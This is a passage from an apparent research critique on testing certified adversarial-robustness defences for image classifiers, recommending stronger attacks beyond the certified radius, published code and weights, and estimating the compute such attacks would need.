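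With a certified defence, no attack should change an image's label within its certified radius, apart from rare sampling errors. If attacks succeed there more often than $\alpha$ allows, the code contains a mistake. If attacks never succeed even well beyond the radius, they may be weak.

The tests should then cover perturbations outside the certificate, including longer ones, $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 8/255, stickers and changes in brightness. They should include attackers who see only labels and attackers who prepare their perturbations on the undefended service. The digit-reconstruction experiment also needs repeating with gradients passing through the denoiser and autoencoder.

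Researchers should publish their code and trained weights so that other people can run their own attacks, because designers often overlook weaknesses in their own work. For example, a reviewer's comment led to the discovery that attackers could beat the first version of AAA by looking for higher margins.

These attacks would take little time compared with training the defence, which took 12 days for ZO-AE-DS. Attacking 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for 400 steps, with 100 noisy copies per step, requires 40 million forward and backward passes through the classifier. At the speed Zhang and colleagues achieved in training, those passes would take about six hours on one graphics card, plus the time for the denoiser and autoencoder.
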